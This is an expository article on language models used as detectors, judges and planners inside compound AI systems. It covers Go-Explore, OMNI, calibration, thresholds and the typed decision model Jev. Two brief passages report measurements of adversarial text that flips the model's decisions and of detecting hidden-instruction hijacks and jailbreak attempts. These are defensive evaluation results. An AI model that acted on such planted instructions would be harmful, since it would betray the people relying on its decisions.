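# Language models as general-purpose components: detectors, judges and planners inside AI systems, and how reliable they are

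## Language models in place of purpose-built modules

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and picking one. Most people know these models as chatbots, but software developers also use them as parts of larger programs, which send the model a question and act on its answer. Engineers now often use a general model with a paragraph of instructions for jobs they once gave to separate modules, each written or trained for one purpose.

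Research on game-playing programs offers a simple example of replacing a purpose-built module with a language model. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm for video games in which points are so rare that ordinary trial and error hardly ever earns any. The algorithm keeps an archive of the situations, or states, it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, tries some actions from there and adds any new states it finds. One step in this loop is deciding whether a state is new enough to keep.

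The 2019 program used a hand-written rule for that component. It turned the screen image grey, shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels and rounded each pixel's brightness to one of a few levels. Frames that look the same afterwards share a "cell", and a state counts as new only if the archive has no entry for its cell. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off in choosing cell size. Cells that are too fine make every frame look new and swell the archive, while exploration stops if they are so coarse that nothing looks new. The shrinking also ignores what the image shows. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) objects that two states far apart in the game can land in the same cell, and the program then drops one of them.

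Using knowledge of the particular game raised the mean score on the game Montezuma's Revenge from about 44,000 to about 666,000. The cells were built from the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held. But someone had to write the code that finds the character and the keys on the screen, and each new game needs its own code.

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces a purpose-built module with a question to a language model. The program gives the archive and the latest state to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asks whether the state is "interestingly new".

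### A question without a specification

Developers don't have to collect labelled examples for this or write game-specific code beyond a short description of the game. The model can also identify states that no programmer anticipated.

Replacing the old rule with GPT-4 removes the definition of a right answer. The rule was crude, but anyone could check whether the program had followed it by looking for the cell in the archive. If GPT-4 returns "yes" for a dead-end corridor, that may be a mistake, or the corridor might have led somewhere with the right key, and nothing in the system can determine which.

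Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check an output. For "solve x³ − x = 0" the two are the same, because anyone can check a candidate by putting it back into the equation. "Is this state interestingly new?" has a loose statement specification and no solution specification. They argue that such gaps block ordinary engineering, because nobody can define how a system should behave without knowing what each of its parts should do, and people end up checking the outputs by hand. In one of their examples, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. They propose writing down the policies and checking each answer against them.

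That remedy is limited, because a builder who could write down exactly what makes a state interesting could replace the model with a few lines of code. Stoica and colleagues themselves count tolerance of ambiguity among the main strengths of language models. So a full specification is least likely to exist for the tasks where a general model is most useful.

### The parts of such a system

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) given all the tokens before it, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The text the builder supplies is the prompt. "Is this review positive? Answer yes or no", followed by the review, is a zero-shot prompt. Adding a few other reviews with their correct answers makes it a few-shot prompt.

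A component is a part of a larger system that takes a defined input and returns an answer that other parts act on. The scaffold is the ordinary program code that calls the model, stores results and carries out decisions. In the game example, it restores the saved state, pastes the archive into the prompt, reads the "yes" and stores the new state. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results, as when a coding assistant edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Much recent work calls the scaffold a "harness". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness.

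A model's performance depends a good deal on its scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 coding tasks with one scaffold and 12% with another. That is one task against six, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence. The paper also cites a controlled comparison that gives stronger evidence. On 169 coding tasks, one package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. Any score for a component therefore measures the model together with its prompt and scaffold.

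A program can make some comparisons without prompting a language model, by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, computed so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96; real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Document search relies on this measure. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025, revised 2026) describes the standard method, in which a program cuts documents into chunks, embeds the chunks and the query, and passes the closest chunks to the language model.

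### Detector, judge, planner

Three roles are common. One is the detector, which reports whether an input is new, abnormal or otherwise worth attention. GPT-4 acts as a detector when it answers the archive question, or when a prompt asks it to read server logs and raise an alarm.

A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs or ideas, such as answers, essays or research proposals. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with teams that use a judge as a filter. The judge gives each of the system's responses a confidence score, and the scaffold sends the low-scoring ones to human experts, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because judges have biases, such as scoring their own outputs too high.

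A planner proposes a sequence of steps towards a goal, such as the searches a research assistant will run before writing. Its mistakes have the widest effect because every later step starts from the plan.

The roles of detector, judge and planner can overlap. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that call tools, keep a memory and plan their own checks, which makes each judge an agent with its own planner. These judges need more computation and take longer.

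A system may also contain a verifier, which is any check that accepts or rejects a candidate solution. A language model can serve as a verifier, as can a test suite or a proof checker. Test suites and proof checkers have the advantage of specifying what counts as a solution in a form that a computer can run.

### Three meanings of "new"

Builders use both detectors and judges to decide whether something is new. Something can only be new relative to a reference set, and systems differ in which set they need.

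For the exploring agent, the set is its own history. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* makes the corresponding distinction for people. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read Macbeth and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The image is new to her even though it is four centuries old. Similarly, a room that an agent enters for the first time is new to that agent, even if others have been there before.

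A system that proposes research ideas needs something closer to Boden's historical sense, which in practice means its ideas must differ from the published literature. That literature is too large to fit in a prompt. Boden's definition includes the hedge "so far as we know", and the same hedge applies when a literature search finds nothing, because the search may have missed earlier work.

"New" can also mean unlike normal data, such as a temperature reading that no healthy machine produces. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some authors use anomaly, outlier and novelty interchangeably, but it distinguishes between them. If the normal data are horses, a zebra is an anomaly, while a new breed of horse is a novelty because it extends what counts as normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) brings these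 related problems under one framework. Each problem involves defining what is normal and looking for departures from it. Those departures may already be familiar to people, as when a machine overheats every Monday and its operators expect it.

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes detecting novelty, which means checking memory for an earlier encounter, from surprise, which is a mismatch between an expectation and what happens. A familiar event at the wrong moment is surprising but not new. The distinction matters when writing prompts. A prompt that includes both the new item and the archive gives a model the information it needs to assess novelty. If the prompt includes only the item, the model can compare it only with expectations formed in training, and its answer will probably be about how unusual the item is in general.

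Interestingness requires more than any of these, since an interesting item must be both new and, in people's judgment, worth pursuing. Television static, for example, is never interesting even though every frame is new.

### Measuring whether the answers are right

Without a specification, a builder can still measure how often a component's answers match reference answers, called the ground truth. A repair log may supply the ground truth on whether a pump failed, but people have to label what is "interestingly new", and people disagree even on easier questions. When three annotators sorted Pan and colleagues' survey responses by industry, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

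The first three rows of the table are based on an example with 1,000 states, 50 of which people have labelled as new. The detector flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of real cases that the detector flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-cases that it wrongly flags | 95 of 950, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are right | 40 of 135, or about 30% |
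| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing | New states score 0.9 and 0.4, old ones 0.6 and 0.1: three of the four pairs are in the right order, giving 0.75 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right | Of 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right |

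Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. The detector in the example finds 80% of real cases with a 10% false alarm rate, yet more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. If half of the 1,000 states were new, the same two rates would give a precision of 89%. Calibration can also change without affecting AUROC. Halving every stated confidence preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but makes a well-calibrated component badly calibrated.

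### From trained modules to agents

Until about 2020, developers built detectors by writing rules or training models on data from the domain. Yang and colleagues sort the resulting methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs into families, including those based on a trained classifier, on the density of normal data around an input, and on the input's distance from that data. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues date the first language-model systems with added components to that period.

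These systems got their usual name in 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with "multiple interacting components", such as repeated model calls, retrievers or external tools. Part of their argument was about cost. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each might raise it to 80%. Compound systems were already common. Their colleagues at the data company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval and 30% chained several steps.

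Two of their leading examples differ from the archive question because ordinary software does part of the checking, and those checks have definite right answers. AlphaCode 2 generates up to a million candidate programs and then filters them, partly by running them. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests constructions and a symbolic engine checks the deductions. These systems' success is good evidence for combining models with exact checks, but much weaker evidence for using a model where no exact check exists.

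Zaharia and colleagues left open whether code or a model should control the sequence of steps. In the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, code mostly controlled it. Sixteen followed workflows that people had laid out in advance, and only one allowed unconstrained exploration, inside a sandbox. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. In the accompanying survey, 41% of systems ran on a single model. To check outputs, 74% of respondents relied on people, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules, with some using more than one method. Only 31 people answered the question about checking, the sample leans towards the researchers' own networks, and the data stop in November 2025, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

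Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now generate portions of their own scaffolds, and they describe a product at OpenAI whose codebase reached about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Evaluation methods lag behind. Chen and colleagues, who extended the literature search for their revised survey to May 2026, find no unified framework for measuring whole systems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that practitioners hope for automated evaluation but still rely on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. They tend to start with quality criteria that they call "fluffy" and then have to turn those into measures, doing the specification work that the prompt had let them postpone.

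## How a prompt makes a general model into a component

Suppose a bicycle-hire company wants to take dangerous bikes off the street as soon as a customer complains. It has a general model, a few thousand messages a week and no labelled data. For each message, the scaffold could fill in a template like this invented one:

```
ROLE      You screen messages sent to a bicycle-hire company.
CRITERIA  Decide whether the message reports a fault that could
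          injure a rider. Dirt and billing problems do not count.
CONTEXT   Earlier message about bike 212: "Brakes squeal a bit."
EXAMPLES  "The saddle was soaking wet."     danger: no
          "Front wheel wobbles at speed."   danger: yes
MESSAGE   "Lever came off in my hand on the hill. Bike 212."
OUTPUT    JSON only: danger (yes or no), severity (1 to 5),
          confidence (0 to 100).
```

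The model returns a line of text, which a parser turns into values that the program can use:

```
{"danger": "yes", "severity": 5, "confidence": 92}
```

The message doesn't mention brakes, but the scaffold looked up the bike's history before calling the model, and the earlier complaint makes it likely that the lever was a brake lever. Other systems retrieve documents at this step. The two examples show the model where the company sets the boundary.

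The scaffold then applies a confidence threshold of 80. If the answer is "yes" with a confidence of at least 80, the scaffold locks the bike remotely. It files a "no" that meets the threshold and sends any answer below it to a member of staff. The company picked 80, and nothing in the prompt or the model makes it the right number.

Parsing fails if the model returns "Yes, that sounds dangerous!" without the JSON, so the scaffold needs a rule for such cases, such as asking again or passing the message to staff. Treating unreadable answers as "no" would leave dangerous bikes on the street. Many systems avoid the problem with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. But a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on models built for this kind of call. One of the systems followed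 the format every time but was right only 55.4% of the time.

Most of those papers evaluate Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A typed decision model such as Jev takes some information, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Jev does this in a single pass through the network, without writing any text (*What Can't Jev Decide?*, 2026). OpenAI launched a similar service soon afterwards, which it says is up to ten times faster than the same model behind the ordinary interface (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In one example call to this service, the input is a photograph of two pelicans and the question "Does this image contain any mammals?", and the answer is a line of JSON with a probability of 0.0 (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026).

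### Forms of answer

The company could ask for the same judgement in several forms.

| Form | Question | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Could this fault injure a rider? | Yes, or a probability of 0.92 | Someone has to choose a cut-off |
| Choice from a list | Is the fault in the brakes, wheels or frame? | Brakes | A message may fit two categories |
| Score | How dangerous is it, from 1 to 5? | 4 | Many messages get the same score |
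| Pairwise choice | Which of these two faults is more urgent? | The first | 100 messages make 4,950 pairs |
| Rubric | How severe is it, and how likely is an injury? | 5 and 3 | Someone has to weigh the criteria |
| Averaged score | How dangerous is it, from 1 to 5? | 4.3 | The program needs the token probabilities |

The averaged score uses information that an ordinary score throws away, namely the probabilities of the digits that weren't picked. A scaffold with access to the probability of every digit can calculate

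score = Σ s · p(s),

where s runs over the permitted scores and p(s) is the probability of the token for s, rescaled so that the permitted scores add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.15 for one message, and 0, 0, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for another. The likeliest score is 4 in both cases, but the averages are 3.6 and 4.3, so staff can see which message to read first. The average does lose some information. Even odds between 1 and 5 give a 3, as does complete certainty of a 3.

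Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested Jev and two open models on 37 public datasets. To get probabilities from the open models, they gave each option a one-token code, read off the probabilities of the codes and rescaled them to sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the model Qwen3.8-27B typically put 99.7% of its probability on permitted codes. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, Jev often missed by a level but still put the reviews in roughly the right order. Its most likely level was right only 57.9% of the time, but its averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.851 with the human ratings, where 1 would be an identical ordering.

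When a model chooses from a list of options, its probabilities have to add up to 1, so it can't give a high probability to each of several correct options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave several models a question that needed two passages to answer, and they put almost all the probability on one passage. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids this problem, but the probabilities of "yes" can be too high. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many mostly rare labels this way, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, although only 4.1% of the labels applied.

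The names and order of the options matter too. In one experiment that Tang and Zheng review, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions, and Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains that order affects some open models because they process text from left to right, so the representation of each option depends on the options before it but not on those after it.

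### Making answers steadier

Programs usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two identical calls can give different answers. The simplest remedy is to call the model several times and take a majority vote, or the mean if the answers are scores. If the answer is a single digit, the mean of many calls approaches the averaged score above, which takes only one call. Repetition is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each call may follow a different line of reasoning and end with different probabilities for the answer.

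Voting removes random variation, but no number of votes will remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. Hosted models also vary for reasons that the builder can't control. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, sent Jev the same 500 examples from each of five datasets four times. Its chosen answer stayed the same for at least 96.4% of them, but its probabilities changed by as much as 0.29, enough to move an answer across a threshold.

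When a model has to choose between two items, builders often ask twice, swapping the order the second time, because order can affect the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on five judge models from 2024 and 2025, keeping the verdict if both calls agreed and recording a tie if they didn't. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because the tie rule discarded correct verdicts along with wrong ones. On a set like LLMBar, it would probably be better to send cases where the two calls disagree to a stronger model or a person.

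Better prompts can reduce the disagreements themselves. When Soumik added step-by-step reasoning and a rubric to the swapped calls, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement probably came from the reasoning. The rubric alone changed the five judges' agreement by between −1 and +2.2 points, while reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

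### Why one model can do so many jobs

The usual explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Much of the human writing in the pretraining data describes something and then judges it, as in product reviews with star ratings, marked essays and forum threads about whether a bike is safe to ride. A model that predicts such text well will often predict the judgement too. Instruction training then teaches the model to respond to requests. Without it, a model given a customer's complaint might continue with another complaint. Examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, but every later token depends on them, which makes similar answers more likely.

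Models can do many tasks without task-specific training. Given only descriptions of 151 categories, Jev picked the right one for 89.5% of assistant requests. Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that examples raised GPT-4o's score on short film-review phrases from 87.0 to 90.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on news topics fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.6.

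These abilities may come from recorded human judgements, and may extend to something as loose as interestingness, but both claims are still suppositions. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that models trained on so much human data "capture human notions of interestingness". They cite an earlier system in support but report no measurements of their own.

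Deußer and colleagues' results suggest that skill at judging one quality doesn't always carry over to others. Jev's scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, but only 0.40 for how helpful a response is and 0.37 for whether it is correct. A judge can assess similarity from the two sentences alone, but has to check correctness against something else. Interestingness seems closer to correctness, since it depends on what people already know and what an idea might lead to.

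Some apparent transfer may also come from test questions in the training data. Jev scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, without writing out any working, and 91.3% on the other subjects. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects, as expected. Deußer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Jev was trained on the questions, though they can't confirm this without the training data. High scores on old public tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model will do well on a new task, such as the bicycle messages.

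Extra training on decisions doesn't reliably help either. Nimble-9B adds a small set of weights, trained on 2,676 synthetic decisions, to the general model Qwen3.5-9B. Iqbal and colleagues compared the two under identical conditions and found that the extra training made the model's probabilities more accurate for assistant requests but lowered its sentiment recognition score on financial news by 12 points. Nimble-9B marked 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, while Qwen3.5-9B marked 159.

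### Prompting a general model or training a small one

The main alternative to prompting a general model is training a small model for the one task. Valdes Gonzalez compared prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three such small models from the BERT family, which output a category instead of text. He measured macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over all categories. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the true-positive rate.

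The best small model, trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled examples, scored higher than prompting on news topics (94.6 against 91.4) and encyclopedia categories (99.4 against 98.8). It tied on short film-review phrases and scored lower on full film reviews (94.8 against 96.5). At January 2026 prices, a million requests cost between $5 and $33 with the small models and between $192 and $2,702 with the prompted ones, not counting the cost of collecting the labels.

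Prompting for short answers has since become much cheaper. Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for 346,009 requests to Jev, or about $26 per million, within the range of the small models. The number of labels therefore matters more to the choice than it did in January. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a trained model needs before it overtakes Jev. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, another relative of BERT, and fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3.5-4B, by adding a small set of task-specific weights.

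| Task | Categories | Jev's macro-F1, no labels | DeBERTa's macro-F1, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needs to overtake Jev | Labels Qwen needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
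| General assistant requests | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | Not clearly reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

The smallest numbers are optimistic because Iqbal and colleagues chose the training settings using a further 498 to 2,994 labelled examples per task, which the table doesn't count. The two tasks with the most categories were also easier than they look, because each model chose among only 18 to 22 options that always included the right one.

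The pattern arises partly because 100 labels can't cover 150 categories. The meaning of the categories probably matters too. "Book a flight" means much the same to everyone, so a description is nearly enough, but annotators of hate speech follow a convention that a short description conveys badly. Jev gave hate speech an average probability of at least 44%, though only 30.9% of the posts were hate speech. About a hundred labels were enough for the Qwen model to do better than Jev.

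A prompt is therefore the better choice when labels are scarce, when there are many self-explanatory categories, or when the categories change too often for retraining. Training is better when the categories follow a local convention and a few hundred labels exist, or when the volume of work is high and the definition is stable. Fine-tuning a general model is a good compromise, because it needed no more labels than DeBERTa on any of the five tasks and far fewer on some. A builder without labels can also use methods other than prompting. *BTZSC* (2026) compares prompted models with embedding models, rerankers (models that score how well a text matches a query) and models trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another.

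Small differences in performance between these methods deserve little weight. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, finds no consensus about when each method works best, and suggests that some methods came out ahead only by chance in the sample tested.

### No defined operating range

A prompted model has no equivalent of a temperature sensor's data sheet, which gives the range over which the sensor's readings are accurate. The model returns an answer in the right form even when the input is far from anything it handles well. In Iqbal and colleagues' study, all 16,234 calls to Jev returned valid probabilities, including the calls about hate speech, where its answers were poor.

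A model may be reliable in one language but not in another, and users can't see this from the output. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, Jev scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, where guessing would give 25%. Surrounding text can also make a model less reliable. Tang and Zheng report an experiment in which researchers added text that left the correct answer unchanged. A neutral addition altered 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions, but text optimised to mislead it altered 61.4%. That kind of attack is a risk for a component that screens messages from fraudsters, but much less of one for the bicycle company.

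### Thresholds that don't carry over

A cut-off of 0.5 is often a poor choice, even though it is the natural one for a probability. In Deußer and colleagues' test on 116 inputs, some of which tried to hijack a model with hidden instructions, Jev raised no false alarms at 0.5 but missed half the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.982, meaning it almost always ranked attacks above harmless inputs, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. For detecting attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, the best threshold was 0.85. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 for finding unfair clauses in terms of service from 0.50 to 0.75. It did not help with finding void clauses in German consumer contracts, because Jev was poor at ranking void clauses above valid ones.

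A threshold may also stop working after deployment. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank at which one message in ten is a complaint until a service outage raises that to four in ten. They simulated such changes by resampling their test data, and moderate ones did little harm. Among the financial sentences that Jev classified with enough confidence to pass the threshold, the error rate rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. But resampling changes only how common each category is, and a real outage would also change what customers write. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a provider can also update a hosted model without the builder's involvement, whereas a company can keep the exact weights of a small model it trained itself.

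### Confidence that may mean little

The 92 in the bicycle example is generated text, like the rest of the answer, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. Token probabilities are a more direct measure, but they aren't automatically better. In a study that Tang and Zheng review, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence that most language models stated in words, but the best three language models did better than Jev. Adjusting a single number made some cheap models better calibrated than Jev too.

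The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. If a component gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.1.

Deußer and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 for Jev when they pooled 279,925 choices from 22 datasets, which is very good. But the ECE on individual datasets ranged from almost zero to 0.279, with the highest on a set of short texts labelled by emotion. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and calibration was worst where accuracy was lowest. In Iqbal and colleagues' test on hate speech, Jev gave 45.5% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right about only 67.4% of those. DeBERTa was also overconfident,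 but it was right 84.2% of the time at the same level of confidence.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still help a scaffold select which answers to send to a person. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on customer questions to a bank. On the emotion labels it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, which is still too low to justify acting on the answers automatically.

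Correcting the numbers with labelled examples can remove much of their error. On hate speech with shifted frequencies, this cut Jev's average ECE from 0.271 to 0.071, while a method that needs no labels cut it only to 0.254. So the bicycle company can start without labelled data, but it will need staff to label some messages before it can rely on its threshold of 80.

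## Recognising new and interesting states during exploration

An agent exploring a game or a simulated kitchen must repeatedly decide whether what it finds is worth keeping or practising. Nobody can label those decisions in advance. Before language models, programs calculated a score from the agent's own records. Newer systems that use language models build on those scores or try to compensate for their faults.

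### Four formulas and how they go wrong

The simplest score rewards the agent for states it has seldom visited. A common form is

bonus(s) = 1/√N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so a state earns 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Without a coarse grouping such as Go-Explore's cells, a clock in the corner of the screen makes every frame a first visit. Grouping avoids this, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that an agent seeking rarely visited states ends up visiting them all equally often, at which point learning stagnates.

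A second score measures how far a new item lies from the items already in an archive:

novelty(s) = (1/k) · Σ d(s, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k archived items closest to s. If the three nearest lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the novelty is 0.3. Any change that increases the distance raises the score, however trivial it is. If d compares where a walking robot ends up, the robot can score well by falling over in a thousand different places. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, treat such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

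The third score is prediction error, the squared difference between what the agent predicts it will observe next and what it actually observes. A large error may mean there is something to learn, but noise also produces large errors. An agent that seeks prediction error will stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

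Learning progress, the fourth score, solves that problem by measuring improvement:

progress = |recent success rate − longer-term success rate|.

Static scores nothing because the agent never gets better at predicting it. But an agent can keep improving at things nobody cares about. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, it endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns, and each pattern is a new skill on which it can make real progress.

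Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that learning progress and related measures come too late, because the program can calculate them only after the agent has made the effort. They propose predicting future progress from past progress. For an idealised learner that searches for ever shorter descriptions of its data, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent could use this result to decide when to give up on a task, but it helps little with tasks the agent has never tried. A language model can judge an untried task from its description alone, in one call.

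### OMNI: filtering out boring tasks

Zhang and colleagues kept learning progress as a criterion for choosing tasks and added a language model's judgement. Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. At the start of each round, the scaffold chooses a task for the agent to practise, such as collecting wood, and rewards it for success.

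The scaffold first tests the agent on the tasks at intervals and keeps a moving average of each success rate. It smooths that average again to get a slower one, and the gap between the two is the learning progress. It ignores the sign of the gap, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. It also adjusts for the success rate that random play would achieve and magnifies progress on tasks where success is still rare. Tasks with more progress get a higher sampling weight.

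The scaffold then prompts GPT-3 with a description of the game, a few worked examples, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to be judged. The prompt includes the goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". GPT-3 sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. The scaffold multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and draws tasks with those probabilities.

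The multiplier almost entirely removes tasks from training if GPT-3 labels them as boring. Crafter had 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. If all 105 showed the same learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86% of the practice without the multiplier and 0.6% with it. An interesting task that GPT-3 wrongly labels as boring would be practised just as rarely as the boring ones.

The researchers also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always fails, to represent everything that is still too difficult. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs. BabyAI is a second test, set in a small grid of rooms with keys, balls and boxes.

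| Measure | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and GPT verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Interesting Crafter tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Mean success on interesting and boring Crafter tasks | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| BabyAI tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In Crafter, learning progress accounts for most of the improvement over uniform sampling, and filtering tasks by the language model's verdict adds a good deal more. The agent trained with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks than the one trained without it, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because an agent that has become good at collecting wood can also do a boring variant of that task, such as collecting three pieces.

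Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an oracle, an idealised filter they had designed. The agent did almost equally well with either. The researchers compared the two at four points in training, on every measure and in both games, and found only one statistically significant difference.

However, the researchers had constructed the boring tasks themselves. In the main Crafter test, these were numerical repeats, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. Two further tests used compounds ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") and synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood"), and the filter helped there too. A few lines of code that look for numbers could have caught the repeats, though catching synonyms requires some knowledge of language. The near-tie with the oracle is good evidence that GPT-3 could recognise near-duplicate tasks, but much weaker evidence that it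 could tell which of two genuinely different tasks was more worth learning.

### One model in three roles

Deciding which states to archive is one of three choices GPT-4 makes in Intelligent Go-Explore. At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 picks the most promising state from a numbered list of archived states. The scaffold restores that state, and GPT-4 chooses an action after seeing which ones have already been tried from there. After a short run of actions (ten in BabyAI), GPT-4 judges whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. In larger games, the scaffold stores every new state first, and GPT-4 then chooses which to remove.

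The prompt describes an "interestingly new" state as one that is novel and either relevant to the task or likely to lead to further discoveries. This is easier to judge than whether a state is interesting in general, because the model has a goal to refer to. The three roles share a prompt history, so one misreading of the game can affect all of them.

Lu and colleagues measured how much each of the model's roles contributes by removing the model from one role at a time. They replaced the model's choice of state or action with a random choice, and its filter with a rule that keeps everything. The BabyAI task was to put one object next to another, and the TextWorld task was a cooking game played through typed commands. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24.

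| Version | BabyAI | TextWorld | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84% ± 14 | 92% ± 10 | 100% |
| No archive filtering | 64% ± 20 | 64% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 |
| No state selection | 48% ± 20 | 76% ± 16 | 96% ± 3.5 |
| No action selection | 24% ± 16 | 0% | 68% ± 9 |
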